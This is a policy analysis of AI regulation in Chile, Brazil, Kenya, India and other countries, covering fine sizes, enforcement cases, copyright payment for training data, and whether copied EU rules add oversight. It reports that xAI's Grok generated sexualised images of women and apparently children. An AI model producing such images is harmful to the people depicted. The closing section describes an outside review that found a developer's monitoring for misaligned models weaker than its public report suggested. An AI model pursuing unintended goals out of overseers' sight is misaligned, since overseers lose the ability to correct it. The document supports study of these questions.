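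The commission also found that the data protection law does not expressly let the agency carry out audits or hire others to do so. Boric's bill would fill that gap for high-risk systems. The commission's other concern was pay. The president of the agency's council would earn 7.1 million pesos a month (about US$7,200), while the heads of comparable Chilean regulators earn about 12 million. If the agency cannot offer its president a competitive salary, it is unlikely to hire people who can evaluate frontier models.

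All this matters less if senators adopt the Kast government's replacement text, which leaves penalties to other laws. The data protection agency would then supervise developers only on their use of personal data.

### Fines measured in minutes

Chile's bill sets a maximum fine of 20,000 UTM, a unit that the tax authorities adjust for inflation every month. In late October 2026, BioBioChile listed one UTM at 72,151 pesos and the dollar at about 985 pesos, which makes the maximum 1.44 billion pesos, or just under US$1.5 million.

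Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $128,000 a minute over 92 days, so Chile's maximum fine equals about 11 minutes of revenue. The table gives the same calculation for other laws and bills, using approximate exchange rates.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | In US dollars | Anthropic's worldwide sales |
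|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, in force | Repeat offence by a large company | 1,700 | Under a second |
| South Korea, in force but mostly deferred | 30 million won | 21,000 | 10 seconds |
| Kenya, bill | KES 5 million, or a share of turnover | 39,000 | 18 seconds |
| Chile, 2024 bill | 20,000 UTM | 1.5 million | 11 minutes |
| Brazil, Senate text | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation | 8.6 million | 67 minutes |
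| EU, model rules | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Depends on turnover | 11 days |

Only the EU's maximum fine grows with a developer's worldwide sales. At 3 per cent of annual turnover, it equals about eleven days of revenue for a company of any size. Brazil's bill caps the fine once a developer's revenue in Brazil exceeds R$2.5 billion. The bill takes the percentage and the cap from the country's 2018 data protection law, which Congress passed before anyone was selling large language models.

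The Kenyan figure comes from Ngugi and is uncertain, because Nyamu's bill leaves the size of administrative fines to regulations. Kenya's Data Protection Act caps fines at KES 5 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so the percentage can only lower the cap, which helps small companies. The bill reuses other parts of that act. If the regulations used the same formula, the maximum fine for a frontier developer would be about US$39,000.

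A developer deciding whether to obey Chilean law would compare the maximum fine with its revenue in Chile as well as its worldwide sales. If it earned US$10 million a year in Chile, the maximum fine would equal almost eight weeks of that revenue, a serious penalty. But the developer could avoid the fine by leaving Chile, and it would have little reason to redesign a model it sells everywhere. Brazil's cap applies to each violation, so a regulator that found several could impose several fines.

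### Orders to stop

A company can decide to break the law and pay the fine. A suspension costs the company more each day until it complies, with no legal cap on the total, and authorities can impose it without having to collect money from a company whose assets are abroad. In Brazil's case against X, the suspension cut off the service while the court was still pursuing the fines.

Brazil's AI bill would allow partial suspensions, which may be more useful than blocking a whole service. A regulator could, for example, stop a developer from selling a new model in Brazil until it handed over its test records, while hospitals and companies kept using the previous one. The developer would have a reason to comply quickly, and its customers would suffer little harm. The bill as introduced in 2023 also let the authority act before finishing its proceedings if it feared damage that would be hard to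 repair. Speed matters when a company may replace its model before a normal case ends.

A regulator with the power to suspend a model also needs the expertise to use that power well. If it cannot tell a good evaluation from a poor one, it could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. A court would probably want technical evidence before it upheld a suspension of a service with tens of millions of users. But a missing document is simple to prove, and the threat of suspension alone may be enough to make the developer produce it.

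### What small regulators have done

Brazil's data protection authority issued its order against Meta on 2 July 2024, less than a week after a new privacy policy let the company train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts. The authority objected that Meta had told users too little, made it hard for them to refuse, and included children's data. Meta faced a fine of R$50,000 for each day it disobeyed.

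The authority lifted the order on 30 August, after 59 days, once Meta had agreed to address these objections, in part by excluding under-18s' data for the time being. If Meta had ignored the order throughout, the fines would have totalled just under R$3 million, or about half a million dollars. Meta could easily have afforded that, so the order itself and the risk of a longer conflict in a large market probably mattered more.

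An authority with 141 civil servants had made one of the world's largest AI developers change its practices. But the case was easy to detect and judge. Meta had announced the policy change itself, and lawyers could decide from the policy's text whether it broke the law, without anyone at the authority having to examine a model. The remedy was also modest, since Meta could train on adults' posts after informing them.

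The authority's wider enforcement record is limited. By Ortunho's count, it finished 27 inspections and imposed six sanctions between 2021 and late 2025, with another 55 inspections still open. Its first fine, in 2023, was R$14,400 against a small telemarketing company. Ortunho says the authority tries to correct conduct before punishing it, so it may have influence even though it imposes few sanctions. The authority may become tougher. According to the industry federation FIEC, the 2026 law that made it a full regulatory agency lets it close premises and seize goods.

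Nigeria has imposed much larger penalties. In May 2021 its consumer and competition commission began investigating WhatsApp's privacy policy together with data protection authorities. In July 2024, after 38 months, the commission fined Meta US$220 million for collecting and sharing Nigerians' data without proper consent and for treating Nigerians worse than users elsewhere. A tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025 and gave Meta 60 days to pay. The advertising regulator also demanded US$37.5 million from Meta for advertisements it had not approved, and the data protection commission imposed a US$32.8 million penalty in February 2025 over targeted advertising.

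Meta said in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. It stayed and reached settlements, including one with the data protection commission in October 2025. The threat was therefore at least partly a bargaining position, which should encourage other regulators in large markets.

The US$220 million fine was about 25 times the most that Brazil's AI bill would allow for one violation. Nigeria could go that high because its competition law permits fines of up to 10% of a company's annual turnover. Even so, the fine equalled only about 12 hours of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, and the investigation took more than three years, during which a frontier developer might release a dozen models. The case suggests that regulators can impose large fines for conduct that continues for years, such as a company's general handling of data, but are less likely to catch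 a flawed test of a particular model before people start using it.

Kenya's experience with Worldcoin shows how much a regulator needs the rest of the government. The project, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to prove that they are human. In May 2023 the data commissioner told the company behind it to stop collecting Kenyans' data, but sign-ups continued until the interior minister suspended the project in August. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected.

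### Political backing and American pressure

The US government has made it riskier for other countries to penalise American technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he regarded as unfair to these companies. The same month, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. That August Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if they kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A country that needs American chips for its own AI projects, as India does, would have to take such a threat seriously.

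Brazil was a main target. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. His trade representative opened an investigation into Brazil's treatment of digital trade, among other subjects. The US government also imposed financial sanctions on Justice Moraes, which it lifted in December. By November it had exempted many goods from the tariff, including beef and coffee. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariff did not authorise tariffs. Trade investigations rest on a different law, so the US can still use them as a threat.

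Other governments have given way to the United States on digital policy. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a joint statement with the United States in February 2026, India agreed to address "burdensome practices" and other barriers to digital trade. The statement does not rule out an AI law, but American negotiators could cite it against one that mainly burdened American developers. Kenya is more exposed to American pressure than either country, because its duty-free access to the American market has depended on regular reviews by the US government.

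American pressure has not stopped Brazil from regulating. In September 2025, with the tariff in force, Brazil adopted the law on children's safety online and upgraded the data protection authority to enforce it. The AI bill has stalled, but the lobbying and the unfinished report in the Chamber can explain the delay without American pressure. None of the American measures was a response to an AI safety rule, so they are indirect evidence of how the United States would react to one.

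Foreign trade pressure probably matters most when a regulator tries to enforce the law. A parliament can pass a law with general duties and see no reaction for years. An official who then proposes suspending an American company's main product could expose exporters of coffee or clothing to trade retaliation, and they would complain to their ministers. A regulator in that position will tend to request information and negotiate promises instead. The problem is smaller with Chinese developers, although China is also a major trading partner of all these countries. In Chile, the government wants light regulation, so the regulator might lack support even without foreign pressure.

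### Borrowing other countries' capacity

Countries could share the technical work. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes, with Kenya among its first members. In one joint exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that the safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. A regulator in Nairobi could use this finding, which a developer in California might have missed. The testers did not need the developers' help because both models were available for download, but tests of the most capable closed models depend on access that developers can refuse unless a law requires it.

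Relying on the EU's findings would save regulators more work. Drug regulators in many smaller countries already base decisions on assessments by European or American agencies. Brazil or Kenya could require a developer to hand over the documents it gives the AI Office, and to report within days any order it receives from the European Commission. Officials could check compliance without doing their own evaluations. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that protects it adequately.

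The EU's tests would not cover every local risk, since its officials look for risks in the Union. They might never test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili or helps fraudsters attack Brazil's instant payment system. The Commission has also had full powers only since August 2026, so there are few findings for other regulators to use. If it was lenient with a developer, for instance under American trade pressure, every country that relied on it would be lenient too.

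Regional groups could give regulators bargaining power as well as shared expertise. Brazil's data protection authority chairs the Ibero-American network of such authorities until 2027, along with a similar network of Portuguese-speaking countries. In May 2023 the Ibero-American network began a coordinated inquiry into ChatGPT. Its members can compare evidence and send a company the same questions, but each must act under its own law. It might be most practical for one well-staffed authority to examine a model and the others to use its report in their own proceedings. Brazil's authority is the obvious candidate once it has filled its specialist posts, provided some of those specialists know how to test a model.

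## Other laws that already bind frontier developers

Laws on online content, personal data, copyright and consumer protection already bind frontier developers in much of the Global South. Governments there have used these laws to change what developers do. No AI law with risk tiers in these countries is known to have done the same, but the comparison is uneven because most of the tiers exist only in bills. The older laws mainly cover what a model produces and what its developer trains it on, and do little about the large-scale dangers that the EU's model rules address.

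### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chat assistant, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. xAI owned X at the time, so governments that put pressure on X were dealing with a frontier developer.

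On 2 January 2026 India's technology ministry, MeitY, gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules for online platforms. A platform that breaks those rules can lose its "safe harbour", which protects it from liability for what its users post. The ministry found X's first answer inadequate. By 11 January, according to Indian officials, X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

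Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires private online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia did the same a day later under its Communications and Multimedia Act, which forbids obscene content. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and objected that the safeguards they described in reply relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised in writing to add further safeguards.

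A consumer group asked Brazil to suspend Grok, but Brazil did not. Instead, on 20 January, the data protection authority, the federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from making sexualised images of children, and of adults who had not consented. They cited the laws on personal data, consumers and children. In February they judged X's response insufficient and ordered it to act.

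On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not consented.

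The dates help to separate these governments' influence from that of others. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after the first change, so the blocks cannot explain it, and Brazil's recommendation came too late to explain either change. India sent its letter before both changes, but French prosecutors widened an investigation of X on the same day as the letter. The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents on 8 January. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general announced another investigation on the day of the second change.

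X would probably have restricted the tool without any pressure from the Global South. Losing access to two countries with more than 300 million people may have sped up the second change, but there is no evidence of how much. The blocked posts and deleted accounts in India and the written promises to Indonesia are each easier to attribute to one government.

None of the four countries used an AI law in the Grok case, which supports MeitY's argument that existing statutes cover many of the harms AI causes. The prohibited tier in Brazil's bill would probably not have covered Grok, as CGI.br concluded, and the EU added a ban on such systems to the AI Act only afterwards. The existing laws worked quickly in part because the images were public and an official could test Grok with a single request.

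### India's rules on synthetic media

In February 2026 MeitY amended the 2021 platform rules to cover synthetic media. The amendments define it as AI-created or altered sound, images and video that appear real, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove illegal synthetic content within three hours of an order from a court or a competent official. The previous limit was 36 hours.

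The deadline affects frontier developers that also run social networks or video sites, such as Meta, Google and xAI. They can meet it by hiring more moderators or automating removals, without changing their models. Platforms have little time to check whether an order is lawful, so they will probably remove some legitimate satire too.

Other parts of the rules apply more directly to the AI model. A company that offers an image or video generator must label realistic output and, where feasible, embed data that identifies its origin. It must also take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making illegal material, such as child abuse images or forged documents. These could include filters or refusal training, so this duty could affect how a developer builds its product.

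These duties apply to "intermediaries", a category that may not include AI developers. A developer could deny that it is an intermediary to avoid the duties, but it would then have trouble claiming the safe harbour.

India's labelling rules are still changing. A draft from October 2025 would have required labels covering at least 10% of an image, but the ministry dropped that requirement. It has since proposed clear labels that stay visible throughout a video, as The Pioneer reported in July 2026. The change would mostly affect how products look. Google has put hidden watermarks in AI images since 2023, and OpenAI began adding identifying data to its images in 2024, so both companies need to do little more to meet the duty to mark the origin of content. No frontier developer is known to have retrained a model because of the rules.

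### Chile's deepfake bill

In July 2026, Chile's Chamber of Deputies gave general approval to a bill on AI-generated content by 128 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It had passed the risk tiers by a much narrower margin in 2025. The Chamber's membership has changed since then, so the two votes are not directly comparable, but content rules appear to divide Chilean politicians much less than a general AI law does.

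A Chilean bill would create a right to "digital integrity", which protects a person's image, body and voice even after death. According to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026), platforms would have to label AI-generated content, remove material within 72 hours of a complaint and have a legal representative in Chile. The bill covers individuals, companies and social networks but not private messaging. Fines would range from 5,000 to 10,000 UTM, or about US$360,000 to US$730,000.

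The duty to have a representative would help Chile deal with foreign companies, and Boric's AI bill does not clearly impose one. The deepfake bill is not yet law and has had no known effect on any developer. In late August it was back with the Chamber's science committee. It still has to pass an article-by-article vote in the Chamber and then pass the Senate.

### Brazil's proposal to make developers pay for training data

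Brazil's AI bill would make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training. The same bill sets the risk tiers, but a developer would owe the money whatever its model's tier and however its customers used the model. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the section, Articles 62 to 66.

A developer that used protected works would have to publish a summary of them, subject to trade secrets, and rights holders could forbid the use of their works. Universities, museums, archives and libraries could use works without paying if they had lawful access and no commercial purpose. The exemption would not cover institutions linked to a company that supplies AI systems, so a developer could not avoid payment by having an affiliated research institute collect the data.

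The bill sets no price. Rights holders could negotiate directly or through collecting societies, and could charge nothing. The payment would have to be reasonable and proportionate, and account for the company's size and how far the model's output competes with the original works. A large developer whose model writes songs would presumably pay more for a music catalogue than a start-up that used the same songs to build a tool for identifying recordings. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* points out that the bill gives no objective parameters for what is reasonable, so courts might have to supply them.

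Under the bill, developers would owe payment only to rights holders who live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians an equivalent right. Neither the United States nor the EU has a general duty to pay for training, so most American and European authors would get nothing. This greatly reduces what a frontier developer would owe. The cost could rise if other countries followed Brazil. In early December 2026, thirteen EU countries asked for changes to copyright rules that would guarantee payment to artists, writers and musicians, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026).

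### Whether training would move abroad

The technology industry mainly objects that developers would train their models abroad and sell the finished products in Brazil. *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a joint statement published by the technology trade association Brasscom, warned that the rules could make AI development in Brazil unviable. The Brazilian Software Association and some agribusiness groups want Congress to delete the section or adopt the EU's approach, which lets companies mine works commercially unless the rights holder objects.

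Sérgio Branco, a lawyer who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, explained the legal problem at a congressional hearing in August, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law of the country where an author claims protection determines how far that protection extends. If a developer copied a Brazilian novel onto servers in Virginia, the novelist would have to sue in the United States, where the copying might be lawful without payment. Branco also warned that large companies could afford licences that would drive start-ups out of the market.

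Luca Schirru, a specialist at a public research institute, told the same hearing that Brazil might only be able to charge developers who train models in the country. He also raised the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. The new model can benefit from a novel that its developer never copied, which makes it harder to establish who owes the novelist money.

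Creators and the Culture Ministry reply that developers are taking a valuable input without paying for it. Menezes and Souza make this argument in *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (2026), and the singer Marisa Monte has led musicians who support the payment duty. The ministry adds that a company must respect Brazilian law if it wants to sell its products in Brazil, wherever it trained them (Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023*, 2025).

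The ministry also doubts that the European opt-out works in practice. Its copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, told the hearing that publishers who refused to let AI companies use their content had lost their place in search rankings.

Frontier developers already do most of their training outside Brazil, so whether the duty would apply to training abroad matters more for them than whether training would move. The ministry's principle is reasonable, but Article 65 does not state it. The duty arises when a company uses works in mining, training or development, not when it sells the resulting model in Brazil. EU legislators addressed the same problem in a recital to the AI Act, which states that a provider's copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place. Without a similar clause, a developer that trains its models in Texas could argue that it owes nothing, while a Brazilian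 start-up would have to pay.

That argument would be weaker for works an assistant looks up while answering a question, because Article 62 defines development to include the application of AI systems. If an assistant retrieves a Brazilian newspaper's article to answer someone in São Paulo, the newspaper could argue that the use took place in Brazil and that the developer owes it payment, wherever the model was trained.

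Deleting the section might not free developers from copyright claims. The Culture Ministry argues that Brazil's 1998 copyright law already requires permission in advance, and that training without it breaks the law in at least six ways for each work. If courts agreed, a right to object combined with a duty to pay would be more lenient than current law. Gandelman reported in July 2026 that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the section. But in November the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said his version would make payment explicit at every stage of development, according to GDA's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego*.

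Some developers already pay for content. The ministry cites licences that OpenAI and Perplexity have signed with news companies. Schirru observed that such deals are mostly with large media groups and leave out independent journalists and authors.

### A court order on Meta's use of news

A São Paulo court has restricted Meta's collection of news content without waiting for Congress. Under new commercial terms due to take effect on 20 November 2026, news outlets could keep using Meta's social networks only if they let Meta copy everything on their websites for its AI. On 3 November the court suspended that condition at the request of associations representing newspapers, broadcasters and magazines. Gama (2026), writing for the newspaper association in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, called it the first known ruling of its kind.

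Meta must keep the outlets' accounts working normally even if they refuse its terms. GDA reported a fine of R$1 million for each day Meta disobeys, up to R$100 million. The daily fine is 20 times what Brazil's data protection authority threatened in its 2024 order on Meta's training data, and the cap is twice the AI bill's maximum for a single violation. The court order is preliminary, according to Jornal Económico's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026). It limits the data Meta can demand from these outlets but doesn't restrict what Meta's models may do.

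### Children and consumers

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Within days, Brazil's federal attorney general's office told Meta to remove chatbots that posed as children and took part in sexual conversations. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. An American senator had also opened an inquiry by then, so it is uncertain how much Brazil's demand contributed to the change.

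Brazil's law on children's safety online, which took effect in March 2026, gives the authorities a firmer basis for such demands. It covers services that children are likely to use, which would normally include a popular chat assistant. Fines can reach 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation. Unlike the AI bill, the law also requires foreign companies to keep a legal representative in the country, which could give regulators a local contact at a frontier developer even if Congress never passes the bill.

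Lawsuits in the United States have had a clearer effect on how chatbots treat teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company in California. Families in other countries could use the controls too, without any action by their governments.

Another Brazilian bill would strengthen consumers' rights. The science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved it on 23 June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, explain in plain language what their algorithms are for, and let people request human review of automated decisions. Several of these rights overlap with those in the AI bill, but they would apply whether or not a system is found to be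 high-risk.

The consumer bill would also let people have their personal data deleted from databases used to train or operate AI systems, with an exception for credit information. This could affect frontier developers more than the other duties. Removing one person's records from a database is fairly easy, but a model trained on them may still reproduce some of the information, and retraining it for each request would be impractical. Since the right refers to databases, developers could argue that they don't have to change the model. The bill has passed only one committee and is not yet law.

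### Dangers outside these laws

For content and data, the evidence so far suggests that other laws constrain frontier developers more than risk tiers do. India made X remove images, and Brazil's data protection authority made Meta change its training plans. However, a developer could obey all of these laws and still release a model that helps criminals break into computer networks. Licensing every book in the training data, for example, doesn't involve testing the model for that ability.

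India's synthetic media rules partly address one such danger by requiring companies to try to stop users from generating illegal material, including content about making explosives or weapons. But the rules define synthetic media as realistic sound, images and video, so they would not cover an assistant that gave the same instructions in writing. Criminal law might punish the person who used those instructions, but it does not require the developer to find out beforehand whether its model can provide them.

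These laws also mostly don't cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Data protection law requires companies to secure personal data, and trade secret law may let a developer sue someone who steals its weights, but neither sets a standard for protecting the weights of a model that could be dangerous if misused.

Content and consumer rules also have little effect on models that only a developer's own staff use, because those models produce nothing for the public. Copyright and data protection laws can apply earlier, because collecting training data may break them even if the developer never releases the model. But a Brazilian authority would first have to learn about the training and establish that Brazilian law applied to it.

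Most of these laws depend on a complaint from someone affected, such as a woman shown in a fake photograph or a newspaper whose articles a company has copied. When a developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities, nobody is in a position to complain unless the model later causes harm. A government that wants to know about these capabilities before a model's release needs a law requiring the developer to test for them and report the results.

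## Whether the copies would add oversight or only signal alignment

The EU and California already require frontier developers to assess dangerous capabilities and report on them. A similar law in Brazil or Kenya would add oversight only if it provided information, testing or control that neither those laws nor the companies' own practices already provide. The bills would add little as drafted, but they could add more if they required things that foreign laws are unlikely to cover, such as tests in local languages.

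### How to recognise a symbolic law

Symbolic alignment means adopting the form of the European law without the means or the will to change companies' conduct. Social scientists have studied such laws since the 1960s. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a statute can reassure the public that someone is dealing with a problem while leaving the regulated companies largely alone.

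Laws that are hard to enforce can come out of an ordinary compromise. Norway's 1948 law on domestic servants gave reformers limits on working hours, but its penalties were almost impossible to apply in private homes, which suited its opponents. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and his colleagues found that many households broke it.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan observed in 1977 that many organisations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect of them and then carry on as before. Lant Pritchett and other development economists have applied the idea to states that copy the form of richer countries' institutions but not their function. An AI authority with an EU-style mandate but no engineers would be an example.

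A law passed for show can have real effect later if somebody has the will and the means to use it. Brazilians call such a law "para inglês ver" (for the English to see), a phrase they usually trace to an 1831 law, passed under British pressure, that declared newly arrived enslaved Africans free. Traders brought in hundreds of thousands more people over the next two decades. But the law was not repealed, and from the 1860s the self-taught lawyer Luiz Gama used it in court to free people imported illegally.

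A law can also be symbolic for one group and effective for another. Kenya's bill could burden a start-up in Nairobi with record-keeping while having no noticeable effect on a developer in California. Whether a law adds oversight also depends on whether we consider one country or all of them together. If a developer had to send Brazil's regulator the risk report it already sends to Brussels, Brazil would gain oversight, but nobody would test the model more thoroughly.

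A law probably adds oversight of frontier developers if it sets an explicit duty for the model, gives a regulator access to non-public information, funds that regulator, and has led to a case. The case is the strongest evidence, because a parliament can enact the other three in a law that nobody uses. The table applies these tests to the EU's rules for AI models and four of the copies.

| Law or bill | Named duty on the model | Access to non-public information | Funded regulator | First case |
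|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules, in force | Yes | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, with a small evaluation unit | Formal information requests, no known fine |
| Peru, in force | No | Can request information | No additional money | None known |
| Brazil, Senate text | Yes, mostly record-keeping | No duty to submit test records | Growing, but not equipped to check model tests | Not yet possible |
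| Chile, 2024 bill | No | Audits of high-risk systems | Agency not yet operating | Not yet possible |
| Kenya, Senate bill | No | Can inspect systems and demand records | Office not yet created | Not yet possible |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan also have no duty specific to frontier models and no known case against a frontier developer. The lack of cases means little so far, because Peru's regulation and the Vietnamese and Kazakh laws took effect only in 2026 and some of their duties do not yet apply. The lack of a duty specific to frontier models matters more, because it will remain unless the rules change.

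### What developers already have to report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter singles out four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that signs the chapter must write a framework for managing these risks and give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators. If a serious incident occurs, the company must make a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

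The Code also requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk among their own staff. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, lists four roles they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in those roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

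Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet their obligations under the AI Act.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for frontier models.

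| Source | What the developer must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report on each model; report serious incidents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries in some cases |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | The public |
| California, SB 53 | Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
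| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| White House accord, voluntary | Set up internal controls, a dedicated team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No authority by law |

The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's companies, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary White House AI safety accord in September 2026. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices the accord recommends.

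The United States has no federal law of this kind. A draft bill would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two of its backers and other House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it, and its sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

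These laws leave developers a lot of room to set their own standards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its own safety policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a copy of such a law could require less of a developer than the developer has already promised.

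### Whether European rules already travel

Developers usually sell the same frontier model worldwide, so Kenyans benefit from tests run for the EU, which is an example of the de facto Brussels effect. A Kenyan duty to run the same tests again would add no oversight.

It is hard to show that EU law caused these tests. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in 2023, and sixteen companies promised similar frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety work fits the Code, but much of that work may have come first. The cause makes little difference to a legislator in Nairobi, because requiring companies to do what they already do adds nothing.

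The argument is much weaker for protections that a company can switch on or off by country. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train AI on Europeans' posts after the Irish regulator objected. Less than two weeks later its new privacy policy took effect in Brazil, and it stayed in force until the Brazilian authority intervened. X's country-by-country blocking of Grok's images fits the same pattern, as does the Nigerian finding against Meta.

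Even when a company offers the same protection everywhere, people outside Europe may be unable to enforce it. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one. Facebook promised them similar privacy controls, but they could not rely on the GDPR if it broke that promise.

Countries that copy the EU's risk tiers would not automatically receive incident reports either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. The EU has no general duty to pass the answers to Brazil or India, and neither SB 53 nor the Code requires developers to inform those countries. However, an official in Santiago can read published frameworks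 and model reports as easily as one in Brussels.

A copied law could add the most oversight for developers outside this baseline. Chinese companies publish many of the best downloadable models, and hospitals and start-ups in poorer countries can run them without paying for access. If those companies test less than the Code requires, a Brazilian duty to document tests would produce new information. But Brazil would also find it hardest to enforce its law against these developers, because many of them earn little there and the government cannot recall a downloaded model.

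### What it takes to judge a frontier model

Published reports can give a misleading picture of a developer's safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found an example when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report instead of the public version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and not Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

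A regulator that read only the public version would therefore probably have overrated Anthropic's monitoring, though it might have reached the same overall verdict. That mistake would matter more with a more capable model, because the verdict could then depend on the monitoring.

The reviewers relied on a document Anthropic had written, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

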